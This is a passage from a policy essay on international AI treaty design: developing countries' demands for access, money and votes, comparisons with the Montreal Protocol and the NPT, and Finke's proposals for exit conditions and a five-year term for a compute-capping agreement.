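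In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for more access to AI for the billions of people who lack it, and said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

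China supported many of these demands but had its own interest in them. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that countries had a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That right would protect both a small country's freedom and the export market for Chinese models.

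Many governments want a say as well. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, said that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to AI's effects had the least say. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) similarly finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. ITU presented the Geneva dialogue, where every government had an equal seat, as a correction, but a seat in a discussion gives a government much less power than a vote on a training limit would.

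### What the older bargains delivered

| Demand | Montreal Protocol | NPT | MIRI's November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | Supplies of CFCs during the delay, and help with substitutes | A right to civil nuclear technology, which suppliers later made subject to stricter conditions | Use of supervised computing for approved purposes |
| Money | A fund that both groups of countries govern | A promise of cooperation from those able to give it, but no fund | Technical help and cost-sharing, with no sum attached |
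| A vote | Tightening the limits takes a majority of developing countries | A vote on amendments, which each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block | No vote on the Council unless both founders agree to add a member |

The Montreal Protocol did better on all three counts, but part of its success would be hard to repeat with AI. Its Multilateral Fund paid countries to replace the chemicals that the treaty banned, whereas countries that want AI chips and models are asking for more of the technology that an AI agreement would restrict. In that respect they are closer to countries that seek nuclear reactors, since a reactor programme can bring a country nearer to a bomb.

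The MIRI team proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. It would also have richer members share the costs, and it expects founders such as the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, when monitoring is most expensive. Access to the clusters could give a hospital in Ghana the computing power it needs without giving anyone there the means to train a dangerous model. It would not satisfy a government that wants to be independent, because whoever runs the cluster can cut off access.

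Promises of benefits may also go unfulfilled after countries sign. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists continuing to enforce early benefit-sharing promises as one of the main hurdles for AI agreements. The NPT, for example, promised cheap peaceful nuclear explosions, but no country ever benefited from that promise. A government that had given up its own AI project in return for a share of someone else's profits would have little recourse if the payments stopped.

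The Montreal Protocol partly dealt with this problem by linking developing countries' duties to the help they received. Copying that link for every AI duty would be dangerous, because a country could then use a funding shortfall as an excuse to train a banned model. The parties could apply the link only to duties that can safely wait. If the money for regulators did not arrive, a country could delay its licensing law but would still have to obey the training limit. Poor countries would have less leverage than they had over CFCs, though rich countries would still have some reason to pay if they wanted the fraud rules to work.

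### Whether an end date would help

Finke examines how an agreement that capped training compute might loosen or end. He surveys earlier weapons and environmental treaties and finds that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. Their exit rules mostly cover members that want to leave early.

He judges possible exit conditions by four tests: whether they track the real danger, whether parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked before. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Developers could also spend the last year preparing to resume work and lobbying governments not to renew the limits. A condition based on progress in safety research would track the danger much better, but there is no agreed way to measure whether progress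 is sufficient. An absence of AI incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

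A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a third of what MIRI's draft requires. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A five-year term would at least force the parties to revisit the compute limit. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end of the term could match a run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

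The plan's weakness is in handling disagreement between the parties. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any country that wants to resume training can block it. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could decide instead, but other countries would then ask why they were left out. He assumes that the first members are the NATO countries and China, which excludes India, Brazil and all of Africa, as well as Japan and South Korea, which supply important parts of the chip industry.

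For those countries, an end date for the limits could even make an unequal start worse. The United States and China would still have most of the chips when the limits expired, and their companies could begin large training runs immediately. A country that had spent five years without its own chips would be no better able to compete than before.

Excluded states would gain more from an end date for the founders' privileges. For example, the United States and China alone could control the council for the first five years. After that, any change to the limits would need a majority of the countries with large AI industries and a majority of the others, as under the Montreal Protocol. Other governments could accept a temporary lower rank more easily if ending it did not require the founders' permission. The training limit itself would stay in force until both groups agreed to relax it, so the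 danger would not return when the privileges ended.

The founders might refuse to sign on those terms, or withdraw just before the change. The Montreal Protocol's rich members accepted a similar voting rule for refrigerants and aerosols, but the United States and China would be sharing control over a technology that both regard as central to their military power. They might agree more readily if the new rule let the other countries block looser limits but not impose tighter ones, which would protect those countries from a private deal between the two.
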